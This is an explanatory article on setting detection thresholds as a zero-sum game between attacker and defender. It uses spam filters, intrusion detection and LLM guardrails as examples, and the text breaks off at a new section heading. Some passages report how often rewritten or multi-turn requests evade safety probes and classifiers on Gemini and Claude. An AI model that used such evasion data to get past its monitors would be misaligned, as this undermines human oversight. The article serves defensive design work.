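# Setting detection thresholds as a zero-sum game between attacker and defender

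## Why is choosing a detection threshold a contest?

A detector is a program that picks out unwanted inputs from a stream of ordinary ones. Spam filters do this for email, fraud monitors for card payments, and intrusion-detection systems for network traffic. Most detectors give each input a numerical score, which is higher the more suspicious the input looks. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores at or above it.

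Spammers, fraudsters and intruders notice what gets through a detector and change what they send. Faulty parts on an assembly line don't adapt in this way, so choosing a threshold for detecting them is routine statistics. With attackers, the best threshold depends on how they will respond to it. This makes the choice a problem in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results also depend on other people's decisions.

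### Scores and the two kinds of error

Suppose a message filter scores every message from 0 to 100. On a typical day it receives 10,000 innocent messages and 100 attacks, such as scams. Most attacks score high and most innocent messages score low, but no threshold separates the two groups completely, because some newsletters look like scams and some scams look like a note from a colleague.

So the filter makes two kinds of error. A false positive is an innocent message that it flags, and a false negative is an attack that it misses. A strict threshold, meaning a low one, catches more attacks and flags more innocent messages. A lenient threshold, meaning a high one, does the reverse. With invented but not absurd numbers, three possible settings look like this:

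| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks missed per day | Innocent messages flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (strict) | 95% | 10% | 5 | 1,000 |
| 50 (middle) | 85% | 4% | 15 | 400 |
| 70 (lenient) | 60% | 1% | 40 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages that it flags. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the filter flags nothing, and climbs to the top right, where the filter flags everything. A filter that guessed at random would trace the diagonal between those corners. A perfect filter would reach the top left corner, catching every attack with no false alarms. Changing the threshold only moves the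 defender to another point on the same curve, so raising the curve requires a better detector.

### The best threshold when attacks stay the same

Which point on the curve is best? Counting correct decisions is a bad way to choose. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the example of a population in which ordinary cases outnumber the interesting ones by 999 to 1: a rule that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time and useless. They minimise expected cost instead, which for each input is

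The defender's expected loss per input is (share of attacks) × (1 − detection rate) × (loss from a miss) + (share of innocent inputs) × (false-positive rate) × (loss from a false alarm).

Suppose the filter's owner loses 1 unit for each false alarm and 50 for each missed attack. Over a day, the owner loses 5 × 50 + 1,000 = 1,250 units with the strict threshold, 15 × 50 + 400 = 1,150 with the middle one, and 40 × 50 + 100 = 2,100 with the lenient one. The middle threshold is best, though only slightly better than the strict one. If the owner lost 100 units for each missed attack, the strict threshold would be best, and if the owner lost only 10, the lenient one would be.

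Deciding message by message gives the same answer. The rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is to give each case the label with the lower expected cost. With costs of 1 and 50, that means flagging a message when the chance that it is an attack exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. In the table, lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 flags another 325 messages, of which 25 (7.7%) are attacks, so flagging them reduces the expected cost. Lowering it further to 30 flags another 610, of which only 10 (1.6%) are attacks, so flagging them increases the expected cost.

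On the ROC curve, this becomes a comparison of slopes. With these costs and 100 innocent messages for every attack, an extra percentage point of false positives is worth accepting only if it raises detection by more than two points. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 raises detection by about eight points for each extra point of false positives, while lowering it from 50 to 30 raises detection by less than two.

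All of this assumes that the table stays accurate. Provost and Fawcett warn that comparing costs in this way treats the conditions as precisely known and static, when in practice both the costs and the share of attacks change. Their remedy is to keep every detector setting that could be best under some conditions and switch between them as the conditions change. This works when the share of fraud rises in December, but it helps much less when attackers change their attacks in response to the threshold.

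### What happens when attackers respond

Suppose the attackers learn that the threshold is 50 and find a way to make every attack score 49 and still work. The filter now misses all 100 attacks, a loss of 5,000 units, and it still flags 400 innocent messages, which brings the total loss to 5,400. With the filter off, the loss would be 5,000. If the owner lowers the threshold to 30 and the attackers lower their scores to 29, the total rises to 6,000. The detection rates in the table were accurate for attackers who had no reason to care about the threshold.

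This is the worst case, and attackers usually can't achieve it, because a message altered enough to score 29 may no longer persuade anybody. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) includes this trade-off in its model. Each change to a message reduces the sender's gain, and the sender leaves the message alone if the changes would lose more than getting through is worth. A strict threshold can therefore help even against an attacker who knows exactly where it is, because it forces the attacker to make larger changes, which reduce the gain further.

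In one experiment, researchers trained a standard spam filter on the archive of a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. When a false alarm counted as ten times as bad as a missed spam message, the filter missed 94 of the 481 and wrongly flagged 2 legitimate messages. The researchers then simulated a sender who changed each spam message to get it past the filter with the least effort. In the simplest of three scenarios, the filter missed all 481. When they gave the filter a model of the sender, so that it could calculate how likely each message was to be disguised spam, the misses fell to 93, with no false alarms.

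The recovery looks almost too good, and the assumptions explain a lot of it. The filter knew what the sender could change, what each change cost and how the sender would choose, while the sender believed that the filter was still the old one. In a scenario that gave the sender a different set of permitted changes, the informed filter still missed 164 messages, against 408 for the uninformed one and 94 before anybody adapted. (The defender here also rebuilt the whole classifier, which is a good deal more than moving a threshold.)

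Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep responding to each other's latest move. In the simplest scenario they never settled, which shows that even clever responses to an opponent's last move can continue forever. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, because disguises that had stopped working in one round worked again in the next.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

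The way out is to look for a choice that holds up even after the opponent has worked out what it is. The simplest setting for this is the two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Matching pennies is the standard example. Two players, call them Row and Column, each put down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. If the coins match, Column pays Row 1. If they differ, Row pays Column 1. The table gives Row's winnings:

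| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1 | 1 |

A pure strategy is one fixed choice, such as always heads. A best response is the choice that does best against a given strategy of the other player. If Column plays heads, Row's best response is heads. Column then does best by switching to tails, Row by switching to tails as well, and Column by switching back to heads. No pair of pure strategies is stable, which was also the problem with the spam filter.

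A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the choices. If Column shows heads with probability q, Row wins 2q − 1 on average by playing heads and 1 − 2q by playing tails. Unless q is one half, one of these is positive and Row can gain by making that choice. At one half both are zero, so Row's choice makes no difference. The same reasoning applies to Column when Row mixes, so when both play heads with probability one half, neither can gain by changing. A pair of strategies that are best responses to each other is called a Nash equilibrium. Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues (2019), in *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity*, cite John Nash's general result that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players may mix.

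The right mixture depends on the stakes and is not always half and half. In another version of the game, Column pays 3 when both coins show heads and 1 when both show tails, and Row pays 2 whenever they differ. This version favors Column, although it looks fair because 3 + 1 = 2 + 2. If Column shows heads with probability 3/8, Row averages 3 × 3/8 − 2 × 5/8 = −1/8 from heads and −2 × 3/8 + 1 × 5/8 = −1/8 from tails. Row therefore loses an average of 1/8 of a unit per round whatever Row does. Column found the probability by making Row's two options equally good, a method that works in many small games.

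von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games"), proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a solution of this kind. Write the payoffs as a matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is what Column pays Row when they choose i and j. Let x be Row's mixed strategy and y Column's, each a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Row's expected winnings are then xᵀAy, that is, the sum of all the entries, each weighted by the probability that the players land on it. The minimax theorem is the statement that

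max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = v.

On the left, Row commits to a mixture first and Column replies knowing that mixture. On the right, Column commits first and Row replies. A player never does worse by replying than by committing first, so the left side is at most the right side in any game. With pure strategies, the two sides can differ widely. In matching pennies, for example, Row gets −1 by going first and 1 by going second. When the players can mix, both sides equal the same number v, the value of the game. For a finite matrix, linear programming finds v and a mixture for each player that achieves it.

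Column has a mixture that keeps its expected loss at or below v whatever Row does, and Row has one that keeps Column's expected loss at or above v whatever Column does. These bounds apply to averages, so Column can still lose any single round. In some games, one cell of the matrix is stable, so neither player needs to mix.

A defender takes Column's part, choosing among thresholds, and an attacker takes Row's, choosing among ways of presenting an attack. In that reading the defender seems to be at a disadvantage. A filter has to run with some setting, and attackers can usually study it before they act, so the defender in effect goes first. Shah, in lecture notes on game theory, draws the relevant consequence of the theorem: in a zero-sum game it makes no difference which player commits first, once both may mix. If the defender is playing the right mixture, an attacker who learns the probabilities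 gains nothing by it, so long as the particular draw stays hidden. (For a filter, mixing would mean drawing the threshold at random.)

Dalvi and colleagues were sceptical of equilibrium strategies, arguing that they assume an opponent who plays optimally and that real opponents mostly don't. This objection is fair for games in general but weaker for zero-sum games, where the defender's guarantee holds against every row of the matrix and every mixture of rows, including foolish ones. The defender does give up the chance to do better by exploiting the opponent's mistakes. A more serious worry is that the attacker may do something that isn't in the matrix, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

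### Where the approach came from

Researchers were studying games between an inspector and someone trying to avoid detection before spam existed. Émile Borel studied games of strategy in the 1920s, and Nakayama traces the subject from Borel through von Neumann to Nash in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games*. In the 1960s, arms control analysts studied inspection games, in which an inspector with a limited number of visits tries to catch or deter a party tempted to break a treaty. Later researchers treated intrusion detection and the placement of scarce defences in a similar way. Dritsoula et al. (2017) note that most of those games have a unique equilibrium in mixed strategies, which is the usual argument for defending at random.

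Dalvi and colleagues brought the idea to machine-learned classifiers, and much of the later work disputed their assumptions. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and instead studied how much an attacker could find out. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, asked whether the attacker and defender's repeated responses to each other have an equilibrium. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, objected that neither side in a security problem really knows the other's costs and aims, and had the defender assign probabilities to the attacker's possible actions.

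Dalvi and colleagues did not try to compute equilibria for their full problem because the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features the classifier uses. Their defender could choose any classifier, and their attacker could choose any rule for altering messages. A defender who is only setting a threshold has a far smaller problem. A few thresholds and a few evasion strategies fit in a table that a person can check by hand, although someone still has to decide which strategies to include.

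## How do evasion strategies and thresholds become a payoff matrix?

The matrix has a row for each evasion strategy, or listed way of presenting an attack, and a column for each threshold. Each cell gives the defender's expected loss when attackers use that strategy and the filter runs at that threshold. Attackers try to maximize this loss, which the defender tries to minimize. To fill in the matrix, the defender has to measure how many attacks get through and how many innocent messages the filter flags, and decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack.

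### The loss in one cell

Write b(a, t) for the bypass rate, the share of attempts with strategy a that go unflagged at threshold t and still achieve their aim. Write f(t) for the false-positive rate at that threshold, which doesn't depend on a, because innocent senders carry on as before whatever the attackers do. The loss is

L(a, t) = b(a, t) + λ f(t).

The false-positive weight λ converts false positives into the same unit as successful attacks, and the product λ f(t) is the false-positive burden.

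The value of λ follows from the earlier formula for expected loss per input, with the bypass rate b in place of the miss rate. If a share p of all inputs are attacks, the formula is

p × b × (cost of a missed attack) + (1 − p) × f × (cost of a false alarm).

Dividing by p × (cost of a missed attack) leaves b on its own, and the number in front of f becomes

λ = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack).

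The first factor is the number of innocent inputs per attack, and the second is the harm of a false alarm, measured in missed attacks. Dividing every cell by the same positive number changes the unit but not which choice is best. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) also divides the defender's whole payoff by p, so its false-alarm term has the same factor (1 − p)/p.

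Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, so p = 0.0001, and a missed attack is as bad as 5,000 false alarms. Then λ = 9,999 × 1/5,000, or about 2, so each percentage point of false positives is as bad as two points of bypass. For example, a million messages would include 100 attacks. One point of false positives would add about 10,000 false alarms, which are as bad as missing 2 attacks, or 2% of the 100.

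The filter with thresholds of 30, 50 and 70 also had a λ of 2. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný note that when attackers don't adapt, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is where the ROC curve's slope equals this value.

People tend to underestimate how much the rarity of attacks matters. A technical report from Net Squared (2007) describes a detector that catches 95% of new attacks and flags only 0.5% of everything else, then examines how likely an alarm is to be real. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a million inputs produce 95 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms are real. *A decision analysis method for evaluating computer intrusion detection systems* (2004) combines the ROC curve and the costs with an estimate of how hostile the environment is, because neither the curve nor the costs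 are enough to evaluate a detector.

The costs are sometimes easy to state. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025), which models someone smuggling data out of a network, sets the cost of losing the data at 100,000 and the cost of an inspection at 100. The lowest threshold prevents most of the theft but leads to high inspection costs, and the highest thresholds let too much data out, so the thresholds with the lowest total cost lie in between.

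The share p is usually harder to estimate, because the defender never counts attacks that nobody noticed. The estimate also matters a great deal. If attacks were one message in 100,000, λ would be about 20, and a threshold that flagged 12% of innocent messages would have a burden of 2.4. The defender would do better to turn the filter off, because the loss would then be at most 1, even if every attack succeeded.

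### The matrix for the message filter

This example returns to the message filter, with new invented numbers and λ = 2. The filter has three possible thresholds, and attackers have three evasion strategies: a plain attack, a reworded one and a disguised one. The table gives the bypass rates, with the false-positive rates underneath.

| | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
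| Reworded | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Disguised | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| False-positive rate | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

With λ = 2, the false-positive burdens are 0.24, 0.04 and 0.01. Adding each burden to the bypass rates above it gives the payoff matrix:

| Defender's loss | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Reworded | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Disguised | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

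In the top left cell, for instance, 2 of every 100 plain attacks succeed. For every 100 attacks, the filter also flags about 120,000 innocent messages, which are as bad as 24 missed attacks. The defender's total loss is therefore 26 per 100 attacks, or 0.26 per attack, and most of it comes from false alarms.

(Attackers gain nothing from the false alarms themselves, which is a reason to doubt that the game is really zero-sum. Other models include them all the same. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) uses a zero-sum game in which every false alert costs the defender a fixed amount.)

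The attacker's best row depends on the threshold. Disguised attacks do the most damage at the strict threshold, reworded attacks at the medium one, and plain attacks at the lenient one. This is the trade-off in Dalvi and colleagues' model, where disguising attacks lowers their scores but makes some of them fail.

One set of assumptions that would produce these bypass rates is that an unflagged plain attack always works, an unflagged reworded one works 70% of the time and an unflagged disguised one works 40% of the time. Dividing by those shares gives the fraction of attempts that go unflagged:

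| Share unflagged | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2% | 30% | 80% |
| Reworded | 9% | 59% | 86% |
| Disguised | 65% | 78% | 88% |

Disguised attacks get past the filter most often at every threshold, but the disguise spoils some of them. At the lenient threshold, plain attacks get through almost as often and none are spoiled, so disguising attacks reduces the total damage. At the strict threshold, hardly any plain attacks get through, so disguising attacks is worthwhile even if it spoils 60% of them. If one strategy did the most damage in every column, attackers would always use it, and the defender could pick the best threshold against that strategy alone.

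### Choosing the rows and columns

The list of strategies (rows) needs more care than the list of thresholds (columns). Leaving out a row can only make the defender look safer than they are, because attackers with more options never do worse, whereas a missing column can only make the defender look worse off. Any list of strategies may still miss an attack nobody has thought of yet. A row that does less damage than some other row in every column can be removed, since attackers have no reason to use it.

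Each row of the matrix should be a strategy that an attacker could use every time, so plain and disguised attacks need separate rows. Suppose the defender instead tested the filter on a batch containing equal numbers of each and entered the average as one row. The losses at the three thresholds would be 0.38, 0.345 and 0.585. But attackers can pick whichever kind works better, so the losses could be as high as 0.50, 0.35 and 0.81.

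Real detectors vary this much between kinds of attack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on requests to Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read the internal state of the language model they guard. At a single threshold, the probe they selected missed 9% of short direct requests, 26% of requests that turned malicious over a conversation, and 42% of requests that another language model had rewritten. These miss rates are most of what a defender would need to fill in the payoff matrix column for that threshold.

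Lisý and colleagues derive the rows of their matrix from theory. Their attackers have one strategy for each threshold, which is to attack as strongly as possible without being flagged at that threshold. In their running example, an attacker guessing passwords chooses how many guesses to make per second. An attack designed for a more lenient threshold than the real one always fails, and any other attack always succeeds, so the cells can be filled in without test attacks. This assumes that attackers can control their scores exactly.

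The model also includes attackers who never adapt. The loss they cause depends only on the threshold, so the defender can add it to the false-positive burden without giving adaptive attackers any more choices.

The matrix needs only finitely many columns for thresholds. A threshold could be any number from 0 to 100, but many thresholds flag exactly the same messages in a finite sample. Suppose the sample has five messages, scoring 12, 31, 47, 52 and 90. Every threshold above 31 and up to 47 flags the same three messages, so all those thresholds have the same measured rates and can share one column. Five different scores give six columns, including one that flags nothing. Kramár and colleagues get a discrete set of results for the same reason when they try every pair of thresholds for a two-stage detector.

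A large sample still gives thousands of columns, far more than the defender needs. Lisý and colleagues prove that if the defender's loss changes by at most Δ between neighbouring listed thresholds, using only those thresholds adds at most 2Δ to the loss. They calculate that 120 thresholds keep the error below 5% of the range of losses if the loss from false alarms and non-adaptive attackers is a convex function of the threshold. A simpler check works for a measured matrix. If every omitted threshold has a listed one that is at most 0.01 worse in every row, omitting them all adds at most 0.01 to the defender's loss.

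The defender can rule out some thresholds because of their false alarms alone. In the example, the defender's loss at the medium threshold is at most 0.45. A threshold that flagged 25% of innocent messages would impose a burden of 0.50, so it would be worse than the medium threshold even if it stopped every attack.

### Measuring the bypass rates

Payoffs should be based on how many attacks succeed, even though it is easier to count how many go unflagged. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrails, which are detectors that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs. It recorded how many attacks passed the guardrail and how many succeeded, meaning they passed and also drew a harmful answer from the model. When the guardrail Llama Guard screened incoming prompts, 70% of attacks passed but only 23% succeeded, averaged over nine kinds of attack. With no guardrail, 24% succeeded. Llama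 Guard therefore stopped few of the attacks that would have worked without it, and most of the attacks it let through would have failed anyway.

The two measures can also rank detectors differently. The same tests included SmoothLLM, which checks how the chatbot answers randomly altered copies of a prompt, and Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta. SmoothLLM let through 49% of attacks and Prompt Guard 60%, but 30% succeeded against SmoothLLM and only 16% against Prompt Guard.

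Filling in the payoff matrix requires deciding what counts as a successful attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper about detectors for its Claude chatbot, compares the answers attackers obtained with those of a model without safeguards. Of 113 reports from people Anthropic had invited to attack the system, nine contained answers to more than six of the ten test questions when an answer needed only half as much detail as the unprotected model's. When an answer needed just as much detail, no report had more than five. A defender who sets the standard too low counts harmless answers as losses, and one who sets it too high ignores partial answers that are useful to an attacker.

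Filtering a test set changes what the miss rate measures. For a later set of automated tests, the Anthropic researchers discarded attack prompts that didn't work even on a model without safeguards, and Kramár and colleagues checked that each rewritten request still produced a harmful response. This keeps harmless messages from affecting the detector's score, but the miss rate then covers only attacks that work. In the message filter, under the assumptions above, a test set containing only working disguised attacks would give miss rates of 0.65, 0.78 and 0.88, while the bypass rates are 0.26, 0.31 and 0.35. The defender has to multiply the miss rates by the share of disguised attempts that work, or the matrix will greatly overstate the danger of the disguised row. The higher figures are correct for an attacker who can tell which disguised messages still work and sends only those, so they belong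 in a separate row.

### Measuring the false-positive rate

The false-positive rate depends just as heavily on which innocent messages the defender tests. Kramár and colleagues tested the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as a detector of cyberattack requests. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, but 14.09% of innocent security questions that resembled attacks, such as how a well-known breach happened. With λ = 2, the coding prompts give a small burden of 0.006, while the security questions give 0.28, which would make the threshold hard to justify.

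The payoff matrix should use the average false positive rate over innocent inputs, weighted by how often each kind arrives. If 1% of innocent prompts were security questions of this kind and the rest were ordinary, f would be 0.99 × 0.3% + 0.01 × 14.09%, or about 0.44%, and the security questions would account for about a third of the false positives. A defender who cares about those users can weight their false positives more heavily, but should do so openly through λ rather than by choosing an unrepresentative sample.

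Live traffic is the best source for those proportions. The Anthropic researchers ran an early version of their classifiers with strict thresholds and found that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports refusal rates for that version's successors from the first week after deployment. The defender has to measure f again after each update to the underlying language model, because thresholds can stop working as intended, a problem described in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026). Any sample is also subject to chance, especially when the rates are small.

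### Capping false positives instead of pricing them

Many defenders set a limit on the false-positive rate instead of using a weight like λ, and choose the threshold that stops the most attacks within that limit. Researchers set the thresholds for the later Anthropic classifiers this way. They tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most test attacks, subject to separate limits on three sets of harmless prompts. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations, and the limit on the other two sets was 5%.

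Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted average of three error rates, with weights of 5 for missed attacks, 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, and 2 for false positives on innocent lookalikes. Dividing by the weight for missed attacks gives a λ of 10 for ordinary traffic and 0.4 for lookalikes. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and because they wanted almost never to flag ordinary prompts but could accept some mistakes on lookalikes.

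With a cap, nobody has to estimate p or choose a weight for a missed attack. A cap also suits a team that can review at most 200 alarms a day. The weighted sum gives the first false alarm and the ten-thousandth the same weight, which is wrong if the later ones go into a queue that nobody reads.

On the other hand, a cap doesn't reward staying well below it, and small changes to it can have large effects. With a cap of 2%, the message filter can run at the medium threshold, where the highest bypass rate is 41%. With a cap of 1.9%, it has to use the lenient threshold, where plain attacks succeed 80% of the time, a result that almost nobody making so small a change would intend.

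A cap also implies a weight, λ, on false positives. Against plain attacks, moving from strict to medium lets through another 28 points of attacks and cuts false positives by 10 points, so medium is better only if λ is above 2.8. Moving on to lenient lets through another 50 points and cuts false positives by 1.5, so medium stays better until λ reaches about 33. Against disguised attacks, medium is best for λ between 0.5 and about 2.7, which doesn't overlap with the range for plain attacks. A defender who chooses medium because of a 2% cap is therefore acting as if false positives matter more when attacks are plain than when they are disguised. Weighting false positives directly seems better when the losses really do add up and somebody can roughly estimate them, but when the constraint is staff time, a cap represents it more accurately.

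### Attacker payoffs with units

So far, every successful attack has counted as one unit of loss. *Payoff Based IDS Evaluation* (Collins, 2009) models the attacker's payoffs in more detail to compare intrusion-detection systems (IDS). Collins objected that the detection and false-positive rates in ROC curves have no units, so an operator can't use them to judge whether a detector frustrates attackers. A detector with few false alarms is little use against network scanning if it detects an intruder only after the intruder has scanned the entire network.

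Collins divides time into rounds and lets the defender respond at the end of each. He caps false positives by staffing, at one per eight-hour shift. With one-minute rounds there are 480 rounds in a shift, so the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.2%. Within that limit he assumes the detector's highest miss rate, which gives D(a), a cautious estimate of the chance of detecting attack a in a round. P(a) is what the attacker gains from a round of that attack. The total then depends on what the attacker wants and on what detection takes away:

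| Attacker's goal | Unit of gain | Effect of detection | Attacker wins by reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over machines | Machines | Loses everything, because the defender restores them | The size of the network |
| Learning what is on a network | Sites identified | Keeps earlier gains but can't continue | The size of the network |
| Flooding a server | Bandwidth | Loses the machines that the defender blocks | The server's capacity |
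| Keeping a hidden connection | Duration | Loses everything, because the defender restores the machine | The time needed to move a file |

For the two goals where a detected attacker loses everything they gained, the expected gain after k rounds is k × P(a) × (1 − D(a))^k. If the gain per round, P(a), is 1 and the chance of detection per round, D(a), is 10%, the expected gain is 0.9 after one round, about 3.5 after ten and 2.4 after twenty. The same detector would look weaker against an attacker who only wanted to learn about the network, because they would keep what they learned before the defender blocked them.

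His worked example is a flood of requests from 10,000 hijacked computers against a server that can handle 500 requests a second, with an invented curve for the chance of detection. A computer that sends more requests does more damage but is more likely to be detected and cut off. The expected gain per computer peaks at three requests a second, where the chance of detection is about 30%. (The printed formula multiplies the gain by the chance of detection, but the peak is consistent with multiplying by the chance of escaping detection.) The rows cross in the message filter example because attackers there also give up some effect for a better chance of getting through.

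Collins compares two systems by how much the attacker gains from the same attack, or by how long the attacker can keep it up. He calls the results qualitative, good for telling whether one defence is notably better than another but not for predicting actual losses. He doesn't compute an equilibrium. His attacker chooses the best attack against a given detector, but the defender doesn't then change the threshold in response.

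The same idea applies to the message filter if some successful attacks do more harm than others. The defender multiplies each bypass rate by the average harm of a success, relative to the harm of the missed attack used to set λ. If a disguised scam took half as much money as a plain one, the losses in the disguised row would fall from 0.50, 0.35 and 0.36 to 0.37, 0.195 and 0.185. Disguised attacks would still do the most damage at the strict threshold, but they would now do the least at the medium one.

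## Is the contest really zero-sum?

Taken literally, the contest isn't zero-sum, because a scammer doesn't care how many newsletters a filter blocks. Every cell of the payoff matrix includes the false-positive burden, and a zero-sum game counts the defender's whole loss as the attacker's gain. At the strict threshold, for example, plain attacks succeed only 2% of the time, but the attacker's payoff in the matrix is 0.26.

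This difference doesn't affect the choice of threshold as long as attackers can't influence the false alarms. Other differences between what attackers want and what the defender fears matter more.

### Why the false alarms change nothing

Suppose the attacker's real payoff is the bypass rate b(a, t), while the defender's loss is still L(a, t) = b(a, t) + λ f(t). The defender uses a threshold policy that runs threshold t with probability y_t. An attacker who uses strategy a then expects

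Σ_t y_t b(a, t).

If the attacker received the defender's whole loss instead, the expected payoff would be

Σ_t y_t b(a, t) + λ Σ_t y_t f(t).

The second sum doesn't contain a, so it adds the same amount to every row and doesn't change the attacker's best responses. The defender's losses are identical in the two games, so the defender's best responses are also the same. The two games therefore have the same Nash equilibria.

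For example, suppose the message filter runs the strict threshold half the time and the medium one half the time. The average bypass rates are 0.16 for plain attacks, 0.235 for reworded ones and 0.285 for disguised ones. Adding the average false-positive burden of 0.14 raises these figures to 0.30, 0.375 and 0.425. Disguised attacks are the attacker's best choice with or without the burden, and by the same margin.

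The equivalence covers the players' strategies but not the attacker's payoff. Dritsoula and colleagues note, for their own version of the result, that the defender's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, while the attacker's may differ. Suppose a game has one attack and two thresholds. One threshold lets through 30% of attacks with a burden of 0.10, and the other lets through 20% with a burden of 0.20. The defender loses 0.40 with either, so both are equilibria, but the attacker much prefers the first. The value of the game is the defender's loss, which includes the burden, so it is not the attackers' success rate.

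(A defender who caps false positives instead of pricing them never faces the objection. The burden then drops out of the matrix, and both sides care only about the bypass rate.)

### Announcing the policy first

A Nash equilibrium treats the two sides as choosing simultaneously, but attackers can usually study a filter before they act. In a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, one side commits to a policy and the other sees it and responds.

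In a zero-sum game with mixed strategies, it doesn't matter who commits first, and this remains true when attackers don't care about false alarms. Attackers who know the defender's probabilities choose the row with the highest expected bypass rate, which is also the row with the highest expected loss for the defender. The defender's best announcement therefore minimises max_a Σ_t y_t L(a, t) and achieves v, the value of the zero-sum game. Ties don't change this result, because rows with the same expected bypass rate also give the defender the same expected loss.

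The threshold in use at any moment must still be hidden from the attacker. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who places sensors in a network while an attacker picks routes to valuable targets. Its smallest example has two routes to two targets and one perfect sensor. The defender gains 1 for each attack detected and loses 1 for each attack missed. An attacker who sees where the sensor is takes the other route, and the defender gets −1. If the attacker knows only that each route has the sensor half the time, they attack along both, and the defender averages 0.

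### Costs that only the attacker pays

Disguising an attack takes work. Suppose this work lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.05 per disguised attempt, where a successful attack is worth 1, and doesn't affect the defender's payoff. The attacker's payoff is now b(a, t) − c(a), where c(a) is 0.05 for the disguised row and zero for the others.

This cost does affect which row the attacker prefers, so nobody can ignore it in the way that attackers can ignore false alarms. But it doesn't depend on the threshold. Subtracting it from the defender's loss therefore leaves the defender's preferences among thresholds as they were. Doing that, and giving the attacker the false-positive burden as before, produces an auxiliary zero-sum game with entries

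L′(a, t) = b(a, t) + λ f(t) − c(a).

*Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi, 2025) describes a game that isn't zero-sum but has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game (Proposition 2). The defender chooses which way to point a set of sensors, and an intruder chooses a path past them. The defender wants to minimise the logarithm of the chance of missing the intruder, plus the cost c_i of sensor schedule i. The intruder wants to minimise the negative of that logarithm, plus the cost r_j of path j. Subtracting r_j from the defender's total and c_i from the intruder's makes the two totals add up to zero. Neither player controls the amount subtracted from their own total, so their best responses stay the same, and so do the equilibria.

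One reason to model the contest as zero-sum is that linear programming solves zero-sum games efficiently, while finding equilibria of general games can be very slow. Bhargav and colleagues go beyond linear programming, using a method in which each sensor updates its own weights. In a game with eight sensors, 50 paths and 65,536 schedules, the method came within 0.001 of the game's value in about 12 seconds.

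Their use of logarithms can understate the average miss rate, though. A schedule that misses 1% of intruders half the time and 81% the other half misses 41% on average, but averaging the logarithms scores it the same as a constant miss rate of 9%. A defender who cares about the number of intruders missed should work with the probabilities themselves, as the message filter does.

For the filter, only the disguised row changes:

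| Auxiliary game | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Reworded | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Disguised | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Suppose the defender uses the strict threshold with probability s and the medium one otherwise. In the auxiliary game, rewording then gives 0.45 − 0.15s and disguising gives 0.30 + 0.15s. Both equal 0.375 when s is one half, while plain attacks give only 0.30. If attackers reword and disguise equally often, the strict and medium thresholds both average 0.375 and the lenient one averages 0.46, so the defender has no reason to change strategy either. The value of the auxiliary game is therefore 0.375.

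The defender's real loss is higher than this, because the auxiliary matrix counts the attackers' spending on disguises as a gain for the defender. That spending averages half of 0.05, and adding the 0.025 back gives a loss of 0.40. Bhargav and colleagues measure their defender's performance in the auxiliary game, so their figures also count whatever the intruder spends on the path as a gain for the defender.

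Making disguises more expensive hasn't helped the defender, whose loss would also be 0.40 if disguises were free (calculated in the next section). The attackers' mixture has to keep the defender indifferent between the strict and medium thresholds, so it depends on the defender's losses, which haven't changed. The defender now uses the strict threshold half the time instead of a third. Fewer attacks get through (26% instead of about 29%), but the extra false alarms cancel the improvement.

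### When it helps to go first

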